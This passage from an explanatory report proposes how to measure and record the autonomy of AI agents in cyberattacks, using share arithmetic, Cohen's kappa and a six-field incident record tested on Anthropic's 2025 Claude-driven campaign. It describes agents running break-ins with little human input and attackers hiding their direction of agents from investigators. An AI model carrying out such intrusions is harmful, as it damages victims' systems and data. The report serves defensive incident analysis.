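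One partial remedy would be to run the same decoy servers, with the same monitoring, every year. That would hold detection steady, at least for attackers who try every server they can find. It would not reveal who gave the agents their orders.

### Why shares flatten near the top

An AI share can't exceed 100 per cent, so when it is already high, a large cut in people's part produces only a small rise in it. When the AI share rises nine points, from 90 to 99 per cent, people's part falls by a factor of ten, from 10 to 1 per cent.

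| AI share of actions | Human actions per 1,000 | AI actions for each human action |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 4 |
| 90% | 100 | 9 |
| 99% | 10 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 999 |

Suppose each of a gang's attacks takes 1,000 actions, and people perform 100 of them in the first year, ten in the second and one in the third. The AI share rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 per cent. Human work per attack falls tenfold each time, but on a linear chart of the AI share, autonomy would seem to level off in the third year. Anthropic's range of 80 to 90 per cent is also wider than it looks, because people would have done twice as much of the work at 80 per cent as at 90.

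Small mistakes matter more when the agent's share of actions is close to 100 per cent. If an analyst finds ten human actions in a log of 1,000 and misses another ten that looked like the agent's, the agent's correct share is 98 per cent rather than 99, and the human share is double what the analyst reported.

The agent's share of actions can rise even when people do just as much work. If an operator types ten commands in each of two attacks, while the agent takes 90 actions in the first and 990 in the second, the agent's share rises from 90 to 99 per cent. The second agent may have accomplished more, or it may have been clumsier. If a report gives the number of human inputs as well as the percentage, readers can tell whether people did less or the agent did more. The number is also still useful when the share stays above 99 per cent and barely changes.

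### Whether two analysts would agree

A series is also reliable only if the people who fill it in answer consistently. If two analysts read the same 50 incident files and often disagree about whether the agent broke in without a person's approval, their answers are a weak basis for comparing autonomy over time.

| | Second analyst: yes | Second analyst: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
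| First analyst: no | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The two analysts agree on 35 of the 50 files, or 70 per cent, but some of that agreement is due to chance. The first analyst says yes for 60 per cent of files and the second for 50 per cent. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes for 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent of files and both would say no for 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent, so they would still agree on half the files.

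Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The analysts agreed 70 per cent of the time, and chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement. They therefore achieved (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, or 40 per cent, of the agreement available beyond chance. Under a common rule of thumb, that is "fair" agreement, one level below "moderate", although the cutoffs are arbitrary.

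Disagreement on this scale is enough to create a false trend. The first analyst found unapproved break-ins in 60 per cent of the files, and the second found them in 50 per cent of the same files. If the second analyst had rated one year's incidents and the first the next year's, autonomy would have appeared to rise by ten points with no change in the attacks. To guard against this, whoever maintains the series should have its current analysts re-rate a sample of old incidents every year.

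Kappa is less informative when nearly all the answers are the same, which will happen more often as autonomous attacks become common. Suppose both analysts say yes to 44 of the 50 files and disagree on the other six, with each saying no to three. They agree 88 per cent of the time. But each says yes 94 per cent of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement of nearly 89 per cent, and kappa is slightly below zero. With so few noes, kappa is weak evidence of whether the analysts could recognise a file that should get one. Publishing the full table of answers avoids the problem because readers can see how rare the noes were.

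### A minimum record

Reports don't need a long questionnaire to become comparable. Six fields would cover most of it, and Anthropic's 2025 campaign is a fair test because so much about it is already public:

| Field | What to write | Anthropic's 2025 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Human role by stage | Whether people acted, approved, watched or were absent at each stage, or "unknown" | People chose targets, approved break-ins, reviewed passwords and made the final choice of data |
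| Human inputs | The number, split into goals, corrections and approvals | Four to six critical decision points per campaign; total unpublished |
| Longest unattended run | Its length and the number of actions in it | Unpublished |
| Denominator | What any percentage is a share of, with both numbers | "Tactical operations" or "total effort", depending on the passage; no numbers |
| Evidence grade | The rung on the ladder of evidence, for each main claim | Between the second and third rungs |
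| Unknowns | What the available records could not have shown | Time spent building the harness; anything done outside Claude |

The human role at each stage comes first because readers can compare the stages that two reports share, even if one report starts at reconnaissance and the other at the choice of victim. Guru and colleagues' study adds that a person directed the final download of the stolen data in the 2025 campaign. This field would capture that fact, which hardly affects any percentage but matters a great deal to anyone asking who was in control. Investigators should enter "absent" only if they checked records that would have shown a person and found nobody. If nobody checked, they should enter "unknown".

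Reports should record the number of human inputs because it can still show change after the AI share has levelled off. Splitting the inputs by kind separates new directions from routine clicks. The longest unattended run shows how long the attack could continue without its operator, which the number of inputs can't show. Reports should also give the number of actions in that run, so that idle time isn't counted as activity.

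The denominator field is meant to keep other writers from repeating a share of the commands as a share of the whole operation. A report that gives no percentage can leave the field blank, and many reports would be better without a percentage.

The evidence grade lets researchers compare claims from different years that rest on the same kind of evidence. Without it, if most of one year's claims come from providers' logs and most of the next year's come from captured servers, an apparent change in autonomy may just be a change in what investigators could see. The unknowns field keeps later readers from treating a missing fact as a zero, and gives them a list of things to ask about when more evidence turns up. Investigators should be free to correct any field later, but they should date and explain each correction so that readers know why a figure changed.

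The list leaves out autonomy levels because readers can work them out from the human role at each stage. It also leaves out unaided recovery and the number of agents per operator, because few investigators would have the records to calculate them.

#### Cost, secrecy and help to attackers

A company responding to a break-in is busy and can't count the attacker's prompts. The victim, the provider and any outside investigators should each record what they can see, under a shared incident number so that nobody counts the same attack three times. The victim's part might take ten minutes. The provider would have much more work if the attacker had spread the operation over thousands of sessions, and would probably need a model to do the counting and people to check a sample. The greater danger is that everyone saves effort by writing "unknown" in all six fields. Regulators could limit that by requiring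 the full record only for serious incidents and asking for a reason whenever a field has no answer.

Victims, police and providers all have legitimate reasons for secrecy, but none of the six fields requires a victim's name, a calendar date or the text of a prompt. Anthropic has already published anonymised findings about hundreds of accounts. Anonymity is harder in a small country with five cases, two of them successful attacks on critical infrastructure, so it would make sense to combine a year's records there before release. California's emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary of its reports every year from 2027, and it could include these fields without revealing more about any one company.

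The objection about helping attackers deserves more weight. A record showing that a particular tool ran for 30 hours without help is close to a product recommendation. CISA has already published the names of five such tools, so a name alone reveals little, but a name paired with a performance figure would help attackers choose a tool. Criminals could also learn from the evidence grade which of their traces investigators had found. Public versions can still report how independent the agent was, but they should leave out the tool, the model and its settings, which could help an attacker build a similar agent. They should also give the evidence grade without identifying the server or log behind it.

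Some attackers will still adapt once they know that investigators count typed instructions. They may give instructions by phone instead, which would lower the recorded number of human inputs even though people directed the agents as closely as before. No form can prevent that, so the unknowns field should list the channels that investigators could not see.
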